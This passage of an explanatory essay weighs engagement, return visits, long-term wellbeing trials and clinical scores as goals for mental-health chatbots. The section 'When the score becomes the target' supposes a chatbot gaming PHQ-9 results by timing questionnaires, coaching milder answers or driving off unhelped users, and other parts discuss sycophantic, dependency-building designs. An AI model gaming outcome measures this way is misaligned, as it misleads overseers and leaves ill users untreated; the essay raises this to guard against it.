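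The choice of engagement measure may matter. The correlation was 0.19 for the number of activities completed, 0.12 for the number of sessions and 0.11 for days of use, though the last figure came from only two trials and could easily have been due to chance. Days of use is the closest of these measures to retention, so the result is discouraging for anyone who uses retention as a measure of success. The evidence was also weaker for anxiety than the average suggests. Only two of the trials' 29 tests found a significant association between engagement and improvement in generalised anxiety. An earlier review, *Effect of Engagement With Digital Interventions on Mental Health Outcomes*, includes a study of OCD symptoms that found no association.

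The small correlation may not mean that using an app more helps people get better. Linardon and colleagues point out that people may use an app more because they are already benefiting. Highly motivated people might also both use the app and recover for other reasons. A trial that randomly assigned people to different amounts of use could settle the matter. The closest evidence from app design is a meta-analysis, *Smartphone apps for depression and anxiety*, which found that apps with more features meant to increase engagement had larger clinical effects. This fits the view that engagement helps, but those apps may also be better in other ways.

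People also leave because they have recovered. Suppose 100 people start using each of two apps. With the first, 40 recover and leave, 40 give up in frustration and 20 are still using it after three months. With the second, 10 recover and leave, 50 give up and 40 are still using it. The second app has twice the retention and a quarter of the recoveries. A developer who optimised for retention would choose the second app, and couldn't tell from usage data which users had left because they recovered. If Ruth learned to live with uncertainty about her headaches, her nightly visits would stop, and the data would look the same as if she had switched to a competitor.

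Some apps also recommend exercises according to a person's symptoms, preferences or progress, but there is much less evidence about whether these recommendations help. The trials that Linardon and colleagues reviewed mostly compared an app with a waiting list, usual care or a placebo, and the correlations concern how much people used an app rather than how well it chose what to show them. A direct test would give some people the exercises they were most likely to open, give others the exercises most likely to help people like them, and compare their symptoms afterwards. The two selections might be similar for most people, but they would probably differ on exposure exercises, which are unpleasant by design and which a system trained on clicks would soon learn to stop recommending. Only two of the 28 trials involved a chatbot, so there is even less evidence about systems that can hold a conversation.

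### Watching for return visits

OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* on 4 August 2025, about three months after withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update. The company says that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes to show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. OpenAI argues that its interests match those of its users, since people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to keep subscribing.

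Ruth would count as a success by all of these standards because her conversations are short, she leaves with the answer she came for, and she returns every night. Ignoring time spent removes one reason to drag out a conversation, but it doesn't discourage reassurance, which works quickly.

Counting return visits as a sign of value assumes that people come back because earlier visits were worthwhile. Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives this some support. In the model, the impulsive self can prolong a visit but can't start one. The deliberate self starts a visit only if it expects the whole visit, including the wasted part, to be worth more than the alternative. If a change to the product lengthens sessions but brings fewer people back, the product has probably become more moreish. A company that tracks only session length can't detect this.

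A return visit is evidence of value, then, only if the deliberate self decides to return and has a realistic idea of what the visit will bring. Neither is clearly true of Ruth. By eleven o'clock she is frightened, and she may not know that reassurance could be prolonging her anxiety. Habit could also bring people back without much thought, and there is evidence that people can come to want an AI more while liking it less. Kleinberg and colleagues note that when people come across a platform's content on another site, the deliberate self has no chance to refuse. A phone notification might have the same effect, so a visit that follows one is weaker evidence than a planned visit.

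Even when both conditions hold, coming back shows only that a visit was no worse than the alternative. In the example above, Ruth still opened the app when she was reading twelve articles and gaining nothing. Alternatives also differ from person to person. Suppose the articles were worth only 1.2 each, with a span of 0.75 and a moreishness of 0.5. Someone with W at 1 would lose 0.2 by visiting and would stay away. Someone with nobody to talk to and little else to do might have W at 0.5, and would gain 2.3. This second person is better off visiting, so their loyalty is not a mistake, but it reflects a lack of alternatives and doesn't prove that the product is good.

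Companies can collect better evidence without giving up behavioural data. OpenAI's statement also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a break lets the deliberate self regain control, so if many people leave as soon as they see a reminder, the impulsive self was probably keeping them there. A company could also ask people how much they want to use a product and compare their answers with how much they use it. Ruth's daytime answer wouldn't match her nightly visits. A large gap would be a warning, but reducing it would be a poor target, because a company could eliminate it by driving her away. Surveys will always be much rarer than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to find out where engagement is a reliable guide. It may be reliable for some of what Ruth does with a chatbot, such as planning meals or drafting emails.

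## What happens to liking, attachment and mental health over weeks of use

Developers can't tell from ratings given within minutes of a reply, or from return visits, whether people still enjoy a chatbot after a month or are any healthier. Since 2025, several teams have recruited people to use chatbots for several weeks and measured how much they liked the chatbot, how attached they became and how they felt in general.

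### Making a chatbot friendlier by degrees

The most detailed of these trials comes from Kirk and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The 2,028 UK adults from their survey talked to Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how "relationship-seeking" the model was, meaning how much it joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had personal experiences and acted as if it cared about the friendship.

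They did this by steering the model. When writing a reply, a language model represents the conversation as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers used thousands of paired replies, one friendly and one impersonal, to find a pattern of numbers that makes friendly replies more likely when added to the activations. Adding the whole pattern (a setting of +1) gave the friendliest version, subtracting it (−1) gave the coldest, and adding or subtracting half gave two milder versions. A fifth group used the unchanged model. In tests, simulated users could get a model to drop a personality set by written instructions, but not one set by steering. The friendlier settings also made the model more sycophantic, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as friendly as a setting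 of 0.28.

They also randomly chose whether each person discussed their own emotional life or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered more questions roughly a month later. Participants weren't randomly assigned to one study or the other, so comparisons between the two are weaker evidence than comparisons within either one.

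Participants rated the model from 0 to 100 after every conversation. After the first, they rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the friendly versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones, which over 19 sessions accounts for the 7-point narrowing. The most appealing version was moderately friendly, and the friendliest put some people off. Friendly and cold versions scored about the same for helpfulness throughout.

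A developer who trained on ratings of first conversations would therefore overestimate, by a factor of almost three, how much more engaging users will find a friendly chatbot after a month. But users still found the friendly versions more engaging at that point.

### Wanting without liking

Attachment to the model grew while the appeal faded. Each week, participants rated their separation distress, meaning how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. Users of the friendly versions scored 6 points higher on average. Distress rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the friendly ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to the model. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as in the single-conversation study.

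Using a friendly version for a month also made people rate themselves nearly 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, and discussing emotional topics raised this rating by 7.5 points. A single conversation had no detectable effect on the rating a month later.

Kirk and colleagues interpret these results using a distinction from research on addiction. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette they will barely enjoy. The researchers used ratings of engagement and likeability to measure liking, and ratings of separation distress to measure wanting. They fitted a trend to each participant's ratings and sorted people by the direction of each trend.

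| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% who wanted the AI more while liking it less showed what the researchers call signals of dependency formation. To express how much friendliness contributed, they used the number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without exposure)

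For every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more would be expected to show the pattern, a difference in risk of about 4 percentage points. For people who had a friendly version and discussed emotional topics, compared with those who had a cold version and discussed politics, the number was 11, or about 9 percentage points.

The researchers counted the pattern itself as "harm", whether or not the participant suffered. The main analysis used only the direction of each trend, so it included anyone whose enjoyment fell slightly and who felt a little sad in the final week. Sadness at an ending is also an imperfect measure of wanting, since people also feel sad when a good holiday ends. Kirk and colleagues accept that healthy friendships lose their novelty while attachment deepens. They are more concerned that participants felt less understood by the AI as the weeks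 passed, which doesn't usually happen as a friendship deepens.

### Better moods but no better health

People felt better straight after talking to a friendly version than to a cold one, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage also shrank. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing into one score for emotional health and one for social health. After four weeks, friendly and cold versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but a small average effect of friendliness.

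People who had discussed their emotions ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than people in a separate study who had talked to the model only once, so Kirk and colleagues suspect that the emotion group missed a benefit rather than suffered harm. That explanation depends on comparing the two studies, and people weren't randomised between them. Any claim that a month of conversations didn't improve people's health depends on the same comparison, because everyone in the main trial used a chatbot.

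*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) tested whether a chatbot's advice helps. In the study, 2,302 UK adults each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, 59.5% said they had followed its suggestions about hobbies. Even among people with the most serious problems, 62% reported following the advice.

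People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse straight after the conversation than those who had discussed a hobby, but there was no detectable difference by the follow-up. Symptoms of depression or anxiety had worsened noticeably for roughly 6–8% of people in every group. Giving GPT-4o background information about the person raised wellbeing a little at follow-up, but not above the hobby group's level.

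People who followed the advice did improve more than people who ignored it. However, this was just as true of advice about hobbies, so people who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so both kinds of conversation might have helped equally. One conversation is also weak evidence about someone like Ruth, who asks the same question every night.

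### Heavy use and loneliness

In those trials, the researchers largely decided how much people talked. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day but could use it for longer. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Shi and colleagues used the same trial to study whether people came to prefer support from AI.

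None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. More worryingly, people who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever condition they were in. Heavy use might have made them lonelier, or lonely people might have had more reason to keep talking. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a year-long study of adults in four English-speaking countries which suggests that both happen. Following people over time helps to establish which came first, but it can't exclude a separate cause, such as a divorce that leads to both loneliness and heavier chatbot use.

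Taking AI away from people who already use it is a better test. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the shorter one, and two weeks after the trial the gap was 0.16. People on the longer break also had more in-person contact. Their emotional state and general wellbeing didn't change significantly.

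Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations that the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without it they had asked relatives or colleagues for help instead, so a chatbot may increase loneliness by answering questions that would otherwise have started a conversation. The benefit of stopping was larger for people who had held an account for longer, but it was unrelated to how long they used AI each day. If long daily use caused loneliness, the heaviest users should have benefited most.

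The effect on loneliness is small, and participants knew which group they were in. Only 74% of the one-day group completed the final survey of the main trial, compared with 86% of the fourteen-day group, although correcting for this gave similar results. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded those who valued it most.

### Trials that found benefits

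Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, report clearer benefits from Flourish, a wellbeing app for students. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks how the user feels, chats briefly and suggests an activity, such as writing in a journal, going for a walk or complimenting somebody. The researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to the app or a waiting list. They asked the app group to use it at least twice a week, and on average those students used it on 3.5 days.

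After six weeks, positive mood was a third of a standard deviation higher in the app group. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but it fell further among students with the app, who also became more resilient and felt a stronger sense of belonging. Mindfulness and flourishing, a broad measure of how well life is going, held steady in the app group and declined in the waiting-list group. Depression, anxiety, stress and negative mood showed no significant change. The students weren't patients and used the app for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week.

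These results don't contradict Kirk and colleagues' findings, because that study compared friendlier chatbots with colder ones, whereas Cachia and colleagues compared an app with no app. Flourish also directs people towards other people, which a friendly manner alone doesn't do. But the trial can't separate the effects of the chatbot, the exercises and the pleasure of receiving something while others wait. Several results were only just statistically significant, and the trial measured many outcomes. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it.

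The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, including over a week of use. It worked better than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as well as talking to a human stranger.

A longer trial was less favourable. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) asked 296 first-year students to spend two weeks messaging a supportive chatbot, messaging a randomly chosen first-year student, or writing short journal entries. The chatbot didn't bring the same benefits as the other student. According to the review, the students who messaged each other had first met briefly in person, which may have helped. A willing peer is also a demanding comparison, since someone alone late at night may not have one to message.

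Evidence on older people is encouraging but limited. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* cites a study of 291 older adults living alone, in which frequent use of an AI smart speaker was associated with less loneliness two months later. However, people recovering from loneliness may be more inclined to use a new device. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three randomised trials with 190 participants. The average effect was a reduction in loneliness of 0.67 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, so the trials can't show whether these systems help.

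### Return visits as a sign of value

OpenAI treats return visits as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests caution, because friendliness made people want to come back more for companionship without improving their health, even as its appeal faded. A company that chose between two versions by how many users returned might pick the friendlier one without giving users any lasting benefit. The trial also raises a problem for Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which people start a visit only if they expect it to be worth their time. Someone who wants a conversation more than they will enjoy it could keep starting visits that aren't worth their time.

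*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found a similar conflict. In one experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, those who used the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). They spent as much time with other people, and their mood was no different. The feeling of being understood by the chatbot grew over the three weeks but declined in Kirk and colleagues' trial, so that decline may depend on the model or the topics.

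People may return to a chatbot for reasons other than their health. Participants found Kirk and colleagues' model about as helpful whether it was friendly or cold, and they might return for that help. People might also return for enjoyment, which is reason enough to watch television even if it has no lasting effect. These reasons can justify return visits to a general chatbot, but they are a weak defence of a product that promises to improve mental health. Frequent users can benefit, as did students who used Flourish more often than the researchers had asked. But the amount of use may be a poor guide to the benefit. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) cites a study of users of Ash, the former wellbeing tool, in which both heavy users and people who used it in short bursts improved.

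None of these trials measured whether people would have kept returning for months of their own accord. Kirk and colleagues paid participants to attend and asked about their intentions. They used a model far smaller than the best systems of its time, and Luettgau and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. A more capable chatbot might be both more helpful and harder to give up.

Most participants came from the general population, and many had few symptoms to improve. An average effect of zero could also hide opposite effects. If a tenth of users improved by half a standard deviation, another tenth got worse by the same amount and nobody else changed, the average would be zero, and Ruth could be in either tenth. Llama and GPT-4o were also general models, not designed to treat illness, so their results are a poor guide to what a chatbot built for therapy could do for people who are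 ill.

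## Clinical outcomes as the goal

A developer who aims at clinical outcomes succeeds when users' health improves more than it would have without the product. To test this, the developer needs an accepted measure of health and a group of similar people who don't get the product.

### How a depression score works

Most trials of therapy chatbots measure depression with the Patient Health Questionnaire, or PHQ-9. Patients mark how often each of nine problems has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals run from 0 to 27. By convention, depression is mild from 5, moderate from 10, moderately severe from 15 and severe from 20. A total of 10 or more is a reason for a clinician to assess the patient for major depression, but it doesn't establish the diagnosis. The GAD-7 measures anxiety the same way, with seven items and a maximum of 21.

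Daniel, another invented patient, fills in the PHQ-9 before and after eight weeks with a therapy chatbot.

| Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Little interest or pleasure | 3 | 1 |
| Feeling down or hopeless | 3 | 1 |
| Poor sleep, or too much | 2 | 1 |
| Tiredness | 3 | 2 |
| Poor appetite, or overeating | 1 | 1 |
| Feeling like a failure | 2 | 2 |
| Trouble concentrating | 2 | 1 |
| Being slowed down or restless | 0 | 0 |
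| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **16** | **10** |

Daniel's score has fallen by 6 points. Researchers usually treat a fall of 5 as the smallest that matters to a patient, so by that standard he has improved. But trials often define "response" as a fall of at least half, which for him would mean a score of 8 or less, and "remission" as a score below 5. He has reached neither. His answer to the last question is also worrying, because he now has thoughts of death or self-harm on some days, which a developer who looked only at his total would miss.

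The fall also does not show that the chatbot helped, because people tend to seek treatment when they feel at their worst, and many bouts of depression ease on their own.

### The Therabot trial

The best-known attempt to deal with this problem is a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built by Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College. They fine-tuned a language model on therapy dialogues curated by experts, and published their results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. All had significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The Therabot group received daily prompts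 to chat for four weeks, and could then use the chatbot as they liked for another four.

*GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, from the National Elf Service, reports that average PHQ-9 depression scores fell by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 on the waiting list after four weeks, and by 7.93 and 4.22 after eight. Anxiety improved by 0.84 standard deviations more with Therabot than on the waiting list at four weeks (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.30) and by 0.79 more at eight. For concerns about weight, Therabot's advantage was 0.82 standard deviations at four weeks and 0.63 at eight. Most of these effects are large by usual standards.

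Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports an average 51% reduction in depressive symptoms among Therabot's users. People on the waiting list also improved, by more than two-fifths as many points as the users at four weeks. The best estimate of Therabot's own effect is the difference between the two groups' improvements, about 3.5 points.

Even that gap may overstate the chatbot's benefit. Participants knew whether they had Therabot, and people who know they are waiting may put off other efforts to get better. The trial also can't separate the effect of the conversations from the effects of daily prompts and expecting to be helped. Staff read Therabot's replies after it sent them and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct something inappropriate. So the trial tested a supervised chatbot, and its researchers warn that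 such systems can be dangerous to people in crisis without clinicians' oversight.

### Tougher comparisons

A waiting list is a weak comparison, and several trials published in 2026 used stronger ones. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to an AI platform called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, Kai's users scored 2.17 points better on the GAD-7 anxiety scale than students in group therapy and 2.15 points better than those on the waiting list. They also reported higher wellbeing than either group. Their depression scores were 1.99 points better than those of the waiting list, and ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* describes their depression results as similar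 to those of group therapy. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ among the three groups.

Group therapy worked no better for anxiety than waiting, as Dolan (2026) points out in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, so Kai's advantage over each was almost the same. The trial therefore doesn't show how Kai would compare with an anxiety treatment that worked. Most students also had fairly mild symptoms. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, which appears to analyse the same trial, gives average starting scores of 7.90 on the PHQ-9 and 7.39 on the GAD-7. About a third of the students didn't complete the follow-up three months later. Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai.

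A chatbot designed for therapy may be no more effective than a general one. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatMind, an app for solution-focused therapy, in which a client works out small practical steps, with ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o. A third group used neither. Among 147 adults, depression fell further over three weeks in both chatbot groups than in the third, by 0.47 standard deviations for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. The two chatbots differed by a fifth of a point on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. Neither significantly reduced anxiety. But this was a pilot with a sample chosen to detect only very large effects, so it could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either chatbot. Only 39% of ChatMind's users completed every session, compared with 62% of ChatGPT's.

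*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative AI, which found modest average benefits. For depression, the average was 0.21 standard deviations, or a little over one PHQ-9 point if scores vary about as much as they did in the Therabot trial. Under a more cautious statistical method, the possibility of no benefit couldn't be ruled out. For anxiety, the average was 0.14 standard deviations, and the confidence interval included zero. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed people for more than three months.

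*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports a larger benefit for depression, 0.40 standard deviations, and almost none for anxiety. This is discouraging for Ruth, but health anxiety is a separate problem, and none of these averages measures the effect of a chatbot designed to treat it.

### Why aim at outcomes

Comparison groups can expose a popular product that does nothing, which ratings and return visits can't. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial with 76 NHS patients in London who were waiting for talking therapy. Some of them received Wysa, a mental health chatbot. They found it easy to use and appreciated having support at hand, and their depression scores improved by 2.62 points. The scores of patients without it improved by 2.59. A company with no control group could have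 advertised the first number alongside the kind comments. (Thirty patients dropped out, so the trial is too small to show that Wysa had no effect.)

Heavy use of a therapeutic AI system doesn't prove that it improves clinical outcomes either. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) compared Limbic Care, a generative AI app, with PDF workbooks. People given the app used it 2.4 times as often as the other group used the workbooks, but both groups improved.

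Aiming for clinical outcomes also allows treatment that people don't like or don't expect to work. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) describes a trial that divided 263 adults with social anxiety among six groups. Four groups took a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) with written feedback on their homework from either an AI or a therapist. The researchers told half of these people the truth about who wrote the feedback and deliberately misled the rest. Beforehand, about three in four participants expected better results from a human. Average scores on a social anxiety scale fell from around 40 to about 28 with the AI and about 26 with therapists, and the difference between the two wasn't significant.

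A developer who had followed those expectations would have insisted on human feedback, at much greater cost. But the course itself may have produced most of the improvement, in which case it would hardly matter who wrote the feedback. A psychologist also checked the AI's feedback before sending it, although none of it needed changing.

Pleasing the user can affect clinical scores, because patients fill in the questionnaires themselves. Someone who has grown fond of a chatbot may report milder symptoms than they have. In the Kai trial, students who felt a stronger bond with the AI improved more. The bond may have helped them, improving may have strengthened the bond, or fondness for the AI may have influenced both sets of answers. Still, affection is less likely to distort an answer about how someone slept over two weeks than a rating of whether a reply was good.

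Clinicians already use clinical outcomes to judge their work. NHS Talking Therapies, the main public therapy service in England, collects PHQ-9 depression scores and GAD-7 anxiety scores throughout treatment and publishes recovery rates. The same standard suits an app marketed for treating depression better than a general chatbot that people use for company, which isn't sold as a treatment.

### Recovery as patients see it

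Patients often want things that symptom scores don't measure. In 2006, Mark Zimmerman and colleagues asked 535 psychiatric outpatients what mattered in deciding whether someone had recovered from depression. The answers they most often called very important were positive qualities such as optimism and self-confidence, feeling like their usual self, and returning to their usual level of functioning. Astrid Chevance and colleagues (2020) asked about 3,000 patients, carers and health professionals open questions and drew 80 outcomes from their answers, including mental pain, motivation and social isolation.

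The PHQ-9 has no item for optimism or mental pain. Patients also report how much their symptoms interfere with work, home life and relationships, but that answer doesn't count towards the total score, so Daniel could reach remission and still be unable to face his friends.

Such omissions can change a trial's result. Kuta and colleagues used a second depression scale that covers how much depression interferes with a person's life. On that scale, neither ChatMind nor ChatGPT did significantly better than no chatbot.

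A developer could respond by measuring more outcomes, such as sleep, days at work or time with friends. Shoshani and colleagues counted wellbeing and life satisfaction among their main outcomes. But when some measures improve while others worsen, somebody has to decide how much each one counts. Health economists base these weights on the preferences people express about states of health.

Another reply is to let patients choose the outcome. In goal attainment scaling, a method dating from 1968, the patient and therapist agree on a goal before treatment and describe five possible results, from −2 (much worse than expected) to +2 (much better). For Ruth, 0 might mean getting through four evenings a week without asking about her headache, and +2 might mean going a whole month without asking. Her score would be a clinical outcome that reflects what she wants from treatment, and it would be easy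 to check against the record of her conversations.

Personal goals have their own weaknesses. An easy goal makes a treatment look good, and a trial can't assume that +1 for Ruth represents the same improvement as +1 for Daniel. An illness can also influence which goal a patient chooses. Someone with anorexia might sincerely choose to lose more weight, and Ruth on a bad night might choose certainty that she has no tumour, which no treatment can provide. Agreeing goals with a therapist reduces this risk, but it also gives the therapist a say in what the patient should want.

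### People hidden by the average

If changes in score followed a bell curve, a rough estimate from the Therabot figures is that about 57% of its users would have improved by at least 5 points in four weeks, compared with 35% of the waiting list. Although Therabot's users improved on average, about 16% would have got worse, compared with 33% of the waiting list.

Defenders of the clinical goal can answer that nobody can observe the same person both with and without treatment, so any judgement about what works has to start from groups. Researchers can use large trials to look for the kinds of people who benefit less, and a clinician can follow one patient's scores and change the treatment if they stop improving. A chatbot that Daniel used every week could do the same, provided somebody had decided in advance what it should do when his last answer rose from 0 to 1.

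Rare harms are a more serious difficulty. If a chatbot gravely harmed one user in a thousand, a group of 336 people, the size of the Kai group, would have only a 29% chance of including a case. Researchers have to look beyond treatment trials to learn about such harms.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) collected 119 articles. The evidence was weakest for some of the most alarming harms. Six of the seven articles on "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot may reinforce a user's delusions, were theoretical, and the seventh tested chatbots on scripted conversations. Of 29 empirical articles on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 also relied on scripted cases or benchmarks. Those studies show that chatbots can respond badly to someone in crisis, but not how the replies affect real people. The review found no research on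 whether sycophancy changes users' symptoms.

The review included 36 articles on dependence, most of which measured people only once. One study that followed 3,843 adolescents found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence didn't predict later anxiety or depression. The best-supported harm was to thinking, since experiments found that people performed worse on some mental tasks after handing work to a chatbot.

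The review doesn't establish that chatbots do more harm than good, because it excluded research on benefits and didn't grade the quality of the studies it included. The reviewers do note that trials of benefit mostly test purpose-built chatbots with safeguards and supervision, whereas many of the reported harms involve general chatbots that people use alone. A good result for Therabot therefore gives little reassurance about the general chatbot Ruth uses.

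### When the score becomes the target

Anyone rewarded for lowering a score may find ways to lower it without making people healthier. English therapy services count a patient as recovered when at least one of their depression and anxiety scores started in the clinical range and both end below it. On the PHQ-9, the depression measure, that range starts at 10, and Daniel finished on 10. A drop of one more point would move him into the range that counts as recovery, while a patient who went from 27 to 15 would have improved twice as much as Daniel and still not count. A service under pressure to report recoveries would therefore have a reason to concentrate on Daniel.

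A chatbot trained to lower PHQ-9 scores could do so without making users healthier. It might present the questionnaire right after a cheerful conversation, or teach users to describe exhaustion as ordinary tiredness. It might also drive away users it wasn't helping. Suppose 60 of 100 users improve by 5 points and 40 get worse by 5, so the true average improvement is 1 point. If 30 of those who got worse stop responding, the average among the remaining 70 rises to 3.6 points without anyone getting healthier.

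These are possibilities, and the trials described here didn't train chatbots on symptom scores. Trial methods also offer some protection. Researchers can collect scores without the chatbot's involvement, follow up with people who drop out, and check questionnaires against interviews or hospital records. Developers could use one scale for training and keep another for testing. A chatbot could still game a score that an outsider collects months later, but that is harder than getting a thumbs-up from a user.

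### Values inside a diagnosis

A clinical goal requires a decision about what counts as illness, and medicine has made some of those decisions badly. The American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. A therapeutic system that pursued clinical outcomes in 1970 might have tried to change its users' sexuality and recorded any apparent change as a success. Today, a widow who can't sleep, eat or enjoy anything a month after her husband's death can score above 15 on the PHQ-9, and people reasonably disagree about whether she is ill or mourning.

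These examples support caution about diagnoses more than they support abandoning clinical outcomes. Most people with severe depression know that it is bad without a psychiatrist telling them. A developer can avoid the worst mistakes by having the system treat only conditions that distress or impair the person, and only when that person wants help. The widow could then decide for herself whether to treat her sleeplessness. This makes the clinical goal depend partly on patients' judgements, so it is less independent but easier to defend.

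### Which products have to prove that they work

In the United States, whether a company must show clinical benefit can depend on how it intends its product to be used. A product is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and regulators can infer that intention from labels, advertising and other evidence. Congress has excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating disease. A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression can therefore expect the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to ask for evidence that it is safe and effective, but may never have to produce any if it sells similar conversations as help with everyday stress.

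This "intended use" test has a sensible basis, since no regulator could demand a trial of everything that comforts people, including novels, dogs and hairdressers. But a medical claim encourages people to rely on a product, perhaps in place of proven treatment. Dolan reports that users of the AI in the Kai trial became less inclined to seek traditional therapy.

But the test is based on the maker's claims, even though the risk depends on how people use the product. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, an ordinary general chatbot reduced depression about as much as ChatMind did. If general chatbots can affect depression as much as those sold as therapy, it is hard to see why only the makers of therapy chatbots should have to measure their products' effects. The test also encourages vague claims, since a company can avoid an expensive trial by promising "wellbeing".

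The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The agency had not yet authorised any. The committee considered hypothetical products, beginning with a prescription chatbot for adults with major depression. Its advice doesn't bind the FDA, and a framework built around prescription devices would not cover most general chatbots. Some US states have passed laws that directly restrict the use of AI for mental health.

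As a first step, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments, launched a regulatory sandbox on 23 November 2026. MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) describes it as a way for regulators, developers, clinicians and people with experience of mental illness to work out what evidence AI mental health products need. The announcement cites research finding that 37% of adults had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing, and acknowledges that some of these chatbots may fall under medical-device rules and others may not. Developers have to apply to take part, and a company that disclaims any medical purpose has little reason to apply.

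## Health measures built on preferences

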